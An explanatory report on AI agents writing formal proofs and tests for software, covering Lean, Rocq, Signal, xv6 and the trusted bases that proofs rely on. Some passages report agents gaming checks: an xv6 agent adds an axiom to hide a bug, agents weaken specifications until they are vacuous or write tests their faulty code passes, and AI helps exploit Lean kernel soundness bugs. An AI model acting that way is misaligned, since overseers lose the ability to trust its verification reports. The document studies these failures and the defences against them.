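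In a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), the user builds the proof step by step. One step might split a claim into its parts, and another might apply a known theorem to one of them. The tool automates many of these steps and produces a complete record of the argument in a small logical language. A short program called the *kernel* then checks that each step in the record follows from the rules of logic. The automation can be complicated and unreliable because the kernel rejects any invalid step.

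Solver-based tools take less work on ordinary code, while proof assistants can handle arguments that no solver would find, such as ones about cryptography. In solver-based tools like Dafny and Verus, a bug in the solver or in the program that generates the proof obligations can let a false claim pass, whereas proof assistants like Lean and Rocq rely on a much smaller kernel to check the logic. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls proof assistants the most powerful and trustworthy kind of formal-methods tool, but adds that even experts find proofs in them slow and error-prone. This combination of trustworthy checking and laborious proof writing suits AI agents, which can retry thousands of times without tiring.

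### The agent's loop

An agent produces verified code by trial and error. It writes the program, runs the verifier, reads which obligation failed, changes the code or the proof, and runs the verifier again. On the pump function, this might go as follows:

1. The agent writes the 32-bit version. The verifier can't prove the last line of the postcondition on the first path.
2. The agent switches the multiplication to 64 bits. The multiplication is now fine, but the verifier can't show that the product fits when the program converts it back to 32 bits.
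3. The agent moves the conversion to after the comparison with the maximum. Any amount that gets this far is no larger than a 32-bit number, so every obligation passes.

Working out why an obligation failed is the difficult part. The program may be wrong, as in the first round. It may also be correct but lack an invariant, or the solver may have run out of time on a true claim, or the specification may be impossible to satisfy. The error message often looks much the same in all these cases.

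Testing before proving saves some of this effort, because a single failed test shows that a claim is false and not worth trying to prove. In Andrews and Zhang's work on the Python interpreter, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 copied each function into Lean, and the copy had to match the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before any agent tried to prove anything about it. A function counted as finished only after a different agent checked the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16 percent of the interpreter and its library. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

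People still direct the work. Galois found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a person to act as "project manager" for the whole proof. In the largest projects of 2026, people mostly decided what the agents should prove.

Nobody has to trust the agent that wrote a proof, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of where it came from. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Factoring a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply the factors to see whether they are right. An agent that guesses, misunderstands the task or tries to deceive its users still can't get a false claim past a sound checker. Tests and reviews offer less protection against an unreliable author, since an agent can write tests that its faulty code passes, and a fluent explanation can mislead a reviewer.

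But the checker is independent only if the agent can't edit the specification (for example, by adding the weight limit to the pump's precondition), skip proofs with "assume" in Verus or "sorry" in Lean, or alter the checking program. If the agent also writes the specification, someone else has to check that it isn't vacuous.

### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

The largest project of this kind so far covered existing code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company, on open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service for *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Each library has one or more entry points, which are short programs that pass a block of generated bytes to the library's functions.

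A fuzz-test entry point already implies a simple specification, which is that the program should not crash whatever bytes it receives. The researchers turned this specification into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that stops the program if something is wrong). Claude wrote the proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The project took a few weeks.

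Testing could never cover that range. The number of possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, and a fuzzer running a million inputs per second for a century would test only about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them.

The theorems are about compiled programs, the instructions that a processor runs, in this case a RISC-V processor. The proof would therefore expose a fault that the compiler introduced, and nobody has to rewrite an old library in a language designed for verification. The disadvantage is that the proofs are long. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 lines per instruction, and the total came to about 180 million lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a total of a billion lines.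 No person could read either amount, but the argument for the proofs doesn't depend on anyone doing so.

OpenNET reports that during this work Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. (In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which an attacker can often exploit.) Attempting a proof exposes such bugs because a single crashing input makes the no-crash theorem false, and a false theorem cannot be proved.

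The guarantee covers only the code that the 239 entry points can reach, and only the absence of crashes and similar errors. An image library that decoded pictures incorrectly could still satisfy it. This matters most where Claude changed the code, because a patch can stop a function from crashing by making it do less, and the theorem doesn't exclude that. The patches therefore need tests or review to show that the libraries still work as intended. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for programs that needed no changes, as well as specifications for those it could not prove.

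The proofs also assume a simplified computer, with one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model in place of Linux and the processor. OpenNET points out that this excludes faults caused by interference between threads, libraries loaded while a program runs, and hardware malfunctions. The theorems don't cover the different instructions that the compiler produces for other types of processor, including those in most phones and servers.

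In the same project, Claude also proved a stronger property for one important component, showing that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. An implementation that returned the wrong data would not satisfy this theorem.

### Proving security properties of Signal

Users of a messaging app want to know not only that it won't crash but also that nobody else can read their messages. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in November 2026 that Google DeepMind had proved properties of this kind for the encryption protocol of the messenger Signal. It used AlphaProof Code, a system of agents built on its Gemini models. Researchers had analyzed the protocol's design before, but code can implement a sound design incorrectly, so the agents worked on the compiled code.

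People wrote the security properties for the project, and the agents wrote the proofs in Lean. The project took four weeks. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports DeepMind's estimate that such work used to take expert teams years.

Reports of the proof's length differ. The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives "over three million lines", and Schock gives over six million. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), which draws on the technical paper, gives about 6.5 million. The last figure is the best to use because it comes from the paper, is the most precise, and is consistent with the other two, which are only minimums.

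The more important number for safety is the roughly 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor description that the proofs take as given, because somebody has to get those lines right. Lean's kernel checks the other 6.5 million lines against them, about 250 for each line taken as given. The agents also flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for closer human review.

The proofs cover how two people start a conversation and exchange messages. They address four properties:

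- **Confidentiality:** an outsider can't read the messages.
- **Authenticity:** an outsider can't forge or alter them.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** the conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft.

All of this assumes that the basic cryptographic operations are secure, and the team used two versions of that assumption. A *symbolic* proof treats cryptography as perfect, so an attacker can intercept, alter and replay every message but learns nothing about its contents without the key. This method finds logical mistakes in how a protocol combines its parts. The team used it to prove that the secret from the opening exchange, or handshake, stays safe from an attacker who has a future quantum computer. A *computational* proof more realistically treats the attacker as a program with limited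 computing power, and shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of the underlying operations. The team used this method for the four properties above, but only against attackers with ordinary computers.

If somebody broke one of the basic cryptographic operations, the theorems would still be true but would no longer protect anyone. Assuming that these operations are secure is normal in cryptography, and it lets different experts study each one separately. The risk isn't negligible, however, because some operations that experts had studied for years have turned out to be weak.

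To check the specifications, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into test versions of the program. In each case, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the version violated a security theorem. This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agents gave up too early. The proofs show that the specifications can exclude at least these two real bugs, though two is a small sample.

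According to EconoTimes, the team verified a small command-line program that uses libsignal, Signal's own library, rather than the whole Signal app, and left out group chats and key generation. Leaving out key generation is a serious limit for users because if a phone produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read every message, even though all the theorems would still hold. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work increased his confidence in the code's privacy protections.

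### When agents write both the code and the proof

People had written most of the code in both projects, so the results show that agents can prove properties of existing programs. An agent that writes the code from scratch can choose a program that is easy to verify, but it can also go wrong in more ways, because one misunderstanding can affect the code, the proof and perhaps the specification.

OpenNET reports that the AI in the Anthropic project also generated an interpreter for part of the Python language. It wrote the interpreter in Rust and used Verus to prove that the program matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves.

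Python is hard to describe formally because, as Andrews and Zhang note, it has no precise written definition, and in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. The researchers therefore also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were edge cases the team already knew about.

The comparison with CPython can catch errors that the proof misses. If the agent had misread how Python rounds negative numbers, it could have put the same mistake into both the description and the interpreter, and Verus would have accepted the result. CPython rounds these numbers correctly, so a random program with a negative division would have revealed the mistake. Few new programs have such a reference. An agent that writes software for a new type of pump, for example, can't compare its results with those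 of a pump that is known to be right.

### The case for putting proof first

Some computer scientists conclude that proof should be the main safeguard for AI-written code. Martin Kleppmann, of the University of Cambridge, made this argument before most of the results above existed. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that if AI makes formal verification much cheaper, people can afford to verify much more software. AI also makes verification more necessary, because somebody has to check the code that agents write. He would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and with such a proof he would prefer the AI's code to handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs". When language models write proofs, "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he writes, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

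Lean FRO (2026), the organization of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports on an AI-assisted proof about the borrow checker of the programming language Move, which makes sure programs use references to data safely. The proof took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, which makes the work four or five times faster. The estimate comes from people who had done the work, not from a comparison with a second team. De Moura also helps direct CSLib, a shared library of computer science in Lean. Later verification projects can build on its theorems, and if each project adds its own, the next one has less to prove. Lean FRO is also working with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation on Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code in Lean.

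The strongest argument for machine-checked proof is that it scales with computing power, covers every possible input, and works just as well when the code's author is careless or hostile. Testing also scales with computing power, but it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Review depends on human attention, which doesn't grow with the amount of code. Proof leaves people to review only the specification, which is usually much shorter than the program and its proof, so they can give each line far more attention.

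The argument is convincing for requirements that people can state completely, such as "never crash" or "follow this published standard". For other requirements, as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty mostly moves to writing the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this point about an engineer who had Claude formalize an existing codebase and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show whether the code is correct, because the AI also chose the model and the properties to prove. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in claiming that experts are still needed. However, the experiments by Vempaty and colleagues support them, since more than a tenth of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests.

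People have to read the specification, because a checker that rejects every invalid proof can still accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Kleppmann's preference for proof over human review therefore goes too far if it means that nobody reviews anything. Reading the specification is much less work than reading all the code, and proof can still come first.

Testing is also useful after the proof is complete. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing an implementation of zlib with a proof in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. The zlib proof had assumed that this code was correct.

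## What a proof takes on trust

For a child to receive 40 milligrams from the pump, more has to be right than the proof about the dose function. The pump's processor must also run the program the way the verifier describes it. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the running system, and that the proof itself does not check. Besides the specification, it usually contains:

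1. the translation of the program into logic
2. the compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions
3. the language runtime
4. the operating system, and the unverified code that connects the program to it
5. the description of the processor
6. the proof checker
7. any axioms, meaning claims that the checker accepts without proof

Researchers have found faults in all seven.

### From source code to a running program

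To prove something about Rust code in Lean, engineers first need a Lean version of the code. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) produced Lean versions of code from cryptographic libraries, using tools that translate only part of Rust. One function in the Plonky3 library was too general for the tools, so the team rewrote its mathematical core by hand for 64-bit integers and proved the rewritten version correct. They describe the rewrite as equivalent to the original, but the Lean proof doesn't establish that. If the rewriting introduced an error, the theorem would still be true of the rewritten function but might not hold for the original.

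Automatic translation can also introduce errors. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) found a fault in a tool that translates a description of the RISC-V processor into Lean. The original language skips B in "A and B" if A is false, but the Lean version always evaluated both. When A was false and B changed something, the Lean description therefore no longer matched the original.

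Most proofs about source code also assume that the compiler is correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested that assumption in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. If the same program behaves differently when compiled with two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning, including early versions of CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof.

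CompCert generated wrong code because of errors in parts its proof did not check. Some were in the front end, which first processes the C source and was unproved at the time. Another was in the description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. Csmith found no optimization faults in the proved middle part of CompCert, though it found them in every other compiler tested. After CompCert's developer fixed the known problems, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong code.

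kirancodes draws the comparison with CompCert after finding the same pattern in lean-zip, the zlib implementation whose fuzzing exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing gives back the original. kirancodes removed the theorems and the documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and had a Claude agent attack the rest. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105.8 million runs, they found no memory faults in the verified code and two faults elsewhere.

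The more serious fault was the runtime overflow, which lay in a C++ function that reserves memory for arrays. For an array of *n* bytes it reserves 24 + *n*, because it needs 24 for bookkeeping, and it didn't check whether the sum fits into 64 bits. A ZIP file's header can claim that the contents are 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long, which gives:

```
24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1)  =  2⁶⁴ + 23,   which wraps around to 23
```

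The runtime then reserved 23 bytes, and the program read the file into them with no effective limit. This is the same mistake as in the 32-bit pump function. The theorem about lean-zip couldn't rule it out, because in Lean's logic an array is a mathematical sequence and takes up no memory. Lean's release notes (2026) record a fix in April.

The other fault was in lean-zip's own code for reading archives, about which no theorems had been proved. The code requested as much memory as the header specified, so a 156-byte file could crash the program. The standard unzip program first compares the size given in the header with the size of the file.

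Verified programs also depend on the operating system to store files and deliver messages. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues tested three systems that coordinate several servers (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and read their code. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the *shim*, the unverified layer between the proved code and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols, even though such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

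These studies suggest that a tester with a limited budget should start with a verified system's shim, file parsers and runtime, and put the least effort into its proved core.

### Proofs about the compiled binary

Engineers can remove the compiler from the trusted base by proving properties of its output. They load the bytes of the compiled program, the *binary*, into the proof assistant, along with a description of what the processor does with each instruction. The proof then exposes any compiler fault that breaks the required property, as in the 2026 projects on open-source libraries and Signal. Keles also points out that programs in every language end up as the same instructions, so one description of the processor replaces a separate description of each language.

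Kaashoek and Zeldovich, of MIT, applied the method to xv6, a small Unix-like operating system written for teaching. Its kernel, the part that controls the hardware, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. Over 102 days, they directed Claude Code agents that produced most of a 1.6-million-line development in Rocq. Their main theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This holds however the eight processor cores interleave their work, and even if the power has failed and come back.

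Kaashoek and Zeldovich list what the result still takes on trust:

| Trusted part | Its job | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The official RISC-V model, written in a language called Sail | Describes how a core executes each instruction | The proof is about a different processor |
| Sail's translator to Rocq | Turns that model into logic | The same |
| The researchers' system model | Describes shared memory, disk, other devices and power failures | Real hardware can do things that the proof never considered |
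| A Python script | Copies the kernel's binary into Rocq | The proof covers bytes that nobody runs |
| Rocq's proof checker | Checks every step | A false theorem can pass |
| Rocq's "Print Assumptions" command | Lists the axioms behind the theorem | An added axiom can go unnoticed |

The list of what the proof takes on trust leaves out the compiler, the linker, the assembler and the kernel's own code, including the assembly that starts the machine. To understand the main theorem, a reader has to read 4,627 lines of the researchers' definitions and the 21,212-line RISC-V model. Together these make up under 2 percent of the development, but that is still a lot to read carefully.

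The trusted descriptions of hardware also had faults. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 short test programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated chip, and checked whether their model allowed each result. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but two could have concealed bugs in the kernel. Their disk model completed requests in the order it received them, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. In their memory model, all cores saw reads and writes in one common order, which the emulator also violated. A proof based on either assumption would have been valid but would not have covered some behavior of real machines. The researchers corrected both models and redid the affected proofs.

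A model that allows too much is less dangerous, because the proof usually can't be completed. The official RISC-V model, for example, allowed one core to accidentally restore an entry that another core had deleted from the table that controls access to memory. Researchers noticed the fault because they couldn't finish a proof about that table.

Proofs against the official RISC-V model also exposed a fault in xv6 that testing had missed. People had tested xv6 only on the emulator QEMU, which by default starts with a memory feature switched on. The RISC-V standard has it off, and xv6 would not have handled the resulting interruptions on hardware that follows the standard. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, including this one.

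A binary-level proof covers only one build. Almost any change to the source moves addresses throughout the binary and breaks proofs that mention them. The researchers updated the proofs 26 times for new versions of xv6. A typical update took an agent 35 minutes, and the longest took 12.2 hours. Making these updates by hand would have been intolerable. The result also doesn't apply to a RISC-V chip that reorders memory operations more freely than the proof's model allows.

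### Axioms and assumptions

A false axiom, like an impossible precondition, may make any claim provable. An assumption inside a single theorem only narrows what the theorem covers, but it is easier to overlook.

Both occur in the proofs for SP1 Hypercube, a system that runs a program and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran correctly. Its developer, Succinct, announced in October 2025 that Lean proofs covered 62 of the RISC-V instructions the system supports. Gunton (2026) examined these proofs in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* and found that they rely on four added axioms. Two assert that a memory-permission check always succeeds, which Lean could not prove before reaching its computation limit. Gunton considers the claim correct for SP1, but Lean has not checked it, so readers have to rely on his judgment.

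The fault in the title concerns an instruction that jumps to a computed address. The processor must add two numbers and set the last bit of the sum to zero, but SP1 skipped the second step. The theorem was still provable because it assumed that the sum was divisible by four, in which case the last bit is zero anyway. A standard set of RISC-V tests includes a sum whose last bit isn't zero, and SP1 failed that test. The fault could make SP1 crash on a valid program, but it didn't let anyone produce false evidence.

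A colleague of Gunton's then had an AI agent list the assumptions and conclusion of every theorem and compare them with the RISC-V standard. One theorem was vacuous because a copying mistake had left it requiring the same value to be both 0 and 1. Several others described loading one byte where the instruction loads two or four. Some proofs were unfinished or missing. By Gunton's count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

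### AI provers and flaws in the checker

An agent rewarded for passing the proof checker gets the same reward for exploiting a flaw in the checker as for finding a valid proof. Klaus and colleagues write that AI output cannot compromise soundness because Lean's kernel checks every proof, but this is true only if the kernel has no exploitable bugs and nobody has added an axiom unnoticed. People rarely produce a false proof by accidentally triggering an obscure kernel bug, but an agent that tries thousands of variations is more likely to.

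An agent can undermine a proof without a flaw in Rocq or any intent to deceive. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to prove a property of the xv6 function that allocates a new file record. The function's code had a bug, which the agent did not identify. It changed the code and added an axiom that covered the problem. Early in the project, when specifications and proofs were in the same files, agents also changed specifications to make the proofs easier, sometimes until the specifications were vacuous.

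AI can also help people find and exploit flaws in the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple sequence of whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Days earlier, they had fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura's comment that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs". People have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in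 the kernel?* notes.

The traditional defence is to keep the kernel small enough for experts to examine all of it. A small kernel can still have bugs, but recovering from one takes little effort, because anyone can rerun the old proofs on the corrected version and see which ones fail.

Auditing the axioms takes just as little effort, and it catches the kind of cheating that the xv6 agent did. It also exposed the very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean has a shortcut that settles a claim by compiling and running code. For one text-processing function, the compiled code gave a different answer from the function's logical definition. Using both answers, the researchers proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. The kernel was not at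 fault, and Lean's list of axioms showed an extra one, which the shortcut adds because it relies on the compiler. The same audit found nothing wrong with the Collatz proof, because that proof exploited a kernel bug, which requires no extra axiom.

A second checker, written independently, should catch bugs that exist only in the first. Kumar's proof also passed Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, but only in a version that was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. Brossard concludes that rechecking was not sufficient against this flaw. De Moura argues that rechecking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs at once and an up-to-date Nanoda would have rejected it. De Moura's argument is stronger for accidental errors. If an agent is searching for weaknesses, a second checker makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The checkers also have to be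 independent of each other. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported the relevant code. Lean's developers now run a public test suite, the Lean Kernel Arena, which scores checkers on valid and invalid proofs.

Lean's official guidance separates honest attempts at a proof from possibly malicious ones, and recommends a tool called *comparator* for the latter. The user writes a trusted file that contains the theorem with a gap where the proof should be, and the prover submits its solution in a separate file. According to Lean's instructions, the user also lists the permitted axioms and can switch on Nanoda as an additional checker. The prover then can't reword the theorem or add an axiom without being caught. Comparator still relies on the checkers it runs. The bug behind the Collatz proof could get past it, as Lean's release notes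 (2026) confirm, but Hulin's bug could not.

High-stakes software needs these precautions more than mathematics does. Mathematicians were certain to scrutinize a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and a Lean user traced the bug within three days. A false proof that a pump computes the right dose would surprise nobody, because everyone expects the theorem to be true.

### Stating what was proved

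Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved, what they were proved about, and what the proof assumes. Loose wording has already caused disputes. In February 2026, the company Cryspen wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of its cryptographic library. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported three in response, two of them in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard. The two companies were already quarrelling. Whether a faulty specification counts as a bug in "the verified code" depends on what that phrase includes.

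The exact version of the software also matters. Gunton found that the SP1 proofs did not record which version of SP1 they described, so a reader could not tell whether the proofs applied to the program in use.

For xv6, an accurate claim would be that one particular binary, on the researchers' model of an eight-core RISC-V computer, prints only what the specification allows, given three named axioms and the six trusted parts in the table. This doesn't guarantee that the system ever prints anything, or that one program can't read another's data. For lean-zip, an accurate claim would be that decompression reverses compression for data under a gigabyte, provided that Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly. The overflow that the fuzzers found showed that this condition didn't hold, though the theorem is still true.

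## Automated testing and its limits

A test runs the real program on a real machine, so it exercises everything that a proof assumes to be correct. Fuzzers exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime this way, and random C programs exposed the faults in CompCert's unproved parts. A test needs no model of the compiler or the processor, but it does need an input and a way to decide whether the output is right, called a *test oracle*. Computers can generate billions of inputs, but a good oracle usually takes thought to design. The kinds of testing differ mainly in what they use as an oracle.

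### Kinds of testing and their oracles

In an *example test*, the oracle is an answer that somebody worked out beforehand. A 20-kilogram child prescribed 2 milligrams per kilogram should get 40 milligrams, so the test calls the dose function with the child's weight and the prescribed rate and checks that it returns 40. Example tests catch old faults that a later change brings back, as well as mistakes in the cases people had in mind, but they usually miss mistakes in cases nobody considered.

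A *property-based test* checks whether a program follows a general rule on random inputs, instead of comparing each output with a known answer. *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) gives two examples of such rules: adding two numbers in either order should give the same sum, and a physics simulation should always conserve momentum. For the pump, a heavier patient should never get a smaller dose if nothing else changes. The 32-bit version of the dose function breaks this rule. At 70 milligrams per kilogram and a maximum of 1 gram, a 60-kilogram patient gets 1,000 milligrams and a 70-kilogram patient gets about 605. The tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the correct dose for either patient.

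Property-based tests are good at finding mistakes that appear at unusual sizes or in unusual combinations of inputs, provided that the random inputs include those cases. If the generator picks any 32-bit number of grams with equal probability, and the pump rejects patients over 300 kilograms, only about one input in 14,000 reaches the multiplication. Properties, like formal specifications, can also be too weak to rule out a useless program. For example, a pump that always returns 0 satisfies the rule that a heavier patient never gets a smaller dose.

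*Fuzzing* requires the least knowledge of what the program is for. Its oracle is a crash, a failed assertion, or an alarm from a tool that detects illegal memory access. Most fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and build new inputs from those that reached new code. Fuzzing is very good at finding memory faults in code that reads files and network messages. It would miss the 32-bit pump fault, because the wrapped multiplication causes no crash.

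AI agents that read code have not made fuzzers redundant. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two systems that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. Between April and September 2026, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and BigSleep, an AI agent that reviews new code every day, found 45. About a quarter of the specific bugs overlapped, but this way of measuring tends to underestimate overlap. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60 percent. On either figure, each system found many vulnerabilities that the other would have missed, and Groß recommends running both.

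*Differential testing* uses a second implementation as the oracle. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) advises programmers to write a slow, simple version of an algorithm beside the fast one and compare their answers. The example is a bug in an old version of a Rust library that searches text for patterns. Asked to find either "any character followed by abb" or "b" in the text "zabb", the library returned "b", although the whole text matches the first pattern. Another programmer's fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no oracle. matklad's own fuzzer found it after first finding a different bug, but matklad knew in advance which bug to look for. Differential testing is the best of these methods for finding wrong answers that cause no crash, but it can't find a mistake that both implementations contain.

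*Mutation testing* checks tests in the same way that planting wrong programs checks a specification. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as removing the maximum from the dose function, and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they have a gap. The test with the 20-kilogram child would still pass because the dose of 40 milligrams is below the child's maximum of 50, so the tester should add a heavier patient. Here too, someone has to set aside changes that have no effect, such as replacing "amount ≤ maximum" with "amount < maximum". Mutation testing also can't reveal a missing feature, because there is no code to change.

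All of these methods struggle with faults that depend on timing. The database SQLite is known for having few bugs, but in 2026 its developers fixed one that had been there since 2010. Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, quotes their explanation that the bug needs very precise timing between two operations. The developers had never seen it happen naturally, and had to add code that forces the timing before they could test the fix. Category Labs, which develops the blockchain Monad, describes a fault that crashed one computer in a test network but not the others, because it appeared only when certain simultaneous operations interleaved in a particular way. One remedy is a simulator that controls the order of events and can try many orders. It has to be part of the design from early on, as matklad describes for the database TigerBeetle.

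### What a clean test record can show

If a program fails each trial independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* trials pass, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability equals 5 percent, because any higher failure rate would make *n* passes in a row less likely than that.

```
(1 − p)ⁿ  =  0.05
n × ln(1 − p)  =  ln(0.05)  ≈  −3
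p  ≈  3/n          (for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p)
```

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that software meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, they would need about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. If the program fails and engineers repair it, the repaired version is a new program and, strictly speaking, they must start testing again.

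Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can establish the low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If testers know only that a program has run for *n* hours without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing.

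Computing power has since weakened the practical part of this argument. A hundred thousand simulated pumps, each running ten times faster than a real one, would complete three billion hours in about four months. For a single function that takes a microsecond, three billion trials take less than an hour. But the bound applies only to the conditions in the simulator. A sensor fault that occurs once in 100 million hours is ten times more frequent than the limit designers want to demonstrate, so the simulator must include it. Designers are unlikely to know how often such rare events happen. The oracle must also recognize every failure. The calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers don't choose inputs at random.

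Evidence from before the tests can also reduce the number of hours. Suppose a proof and other checks justify 99 percent confidence that the pump's software has no fault. If it does have one, a failure rate far above 1/*n* would almost certainly have shown up in *n* hours of testing, and a rate far below that does little harm. The worst case is therefore a rate of about 1/*n*, and a fault like that stays hidden for *n* hours with a probability of about 37 percent. The probability of a failure in the next hour is then at most about:

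```
0.01 × 0.37 × 1/n  ≈  0.0037/n
```

If we start with 99 percent confidence that the software has no faults, 3.7 million hours of testing without a failure would bring the expected failure rate to at most one in a billion per hour. A thousand pumps simulated in real time would cover those hours in five months. But the result depends mostly on the initial 99 percent, which testing can't supply. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point more generally: when testing time falls far short of the target, people must already have nearly all the confidence they hope to end up with. Researchers have found faults in the trusted bases that proofs rely on, which is a reason to be careful about claiming 99 percent confidence based on a proof.

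### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Suppose a doctor's guideline allows 2 milligrams per kilogram per day, and a coding agent misreads this as the limit for each dose. It writes a program that allows 2 milligrams per kilogram in every dose, and then a test that expects the same limit. The test passes, and it would also score well in mutation testing, because it fails whenever the program's incorrect limit is changed. A human programmer can make the same mistake, which is one reason careful teams have somebody else write some of the tests. When an agent writes both the program and the test in one session, that separation is lost unless someone restores it.

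Few studies have directly measured how often an agent's tests repeat its own misreading. There is better evidence of a related weakness, that agents write tests their faulty code can pass. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to implement the compression format Zstd in Rust. The 26 prompts differed only in the method they told the agent to use, such as fuzzing, property-based testing, mutation testing or Lean. Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted how many of the resulting programs passed every test in a hidden set.

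No method did much better than the rest, and agents with no instructions about testing did well above average. At the higher effort level, agents could usually get their own tests to pass, but the tests were poor. For example, Zstd can split data into four streams, and agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up their order would still pass. Agents told to use property-based testing often checked trivial rules or generated random inputs that the program rejected immediately, and those told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties.

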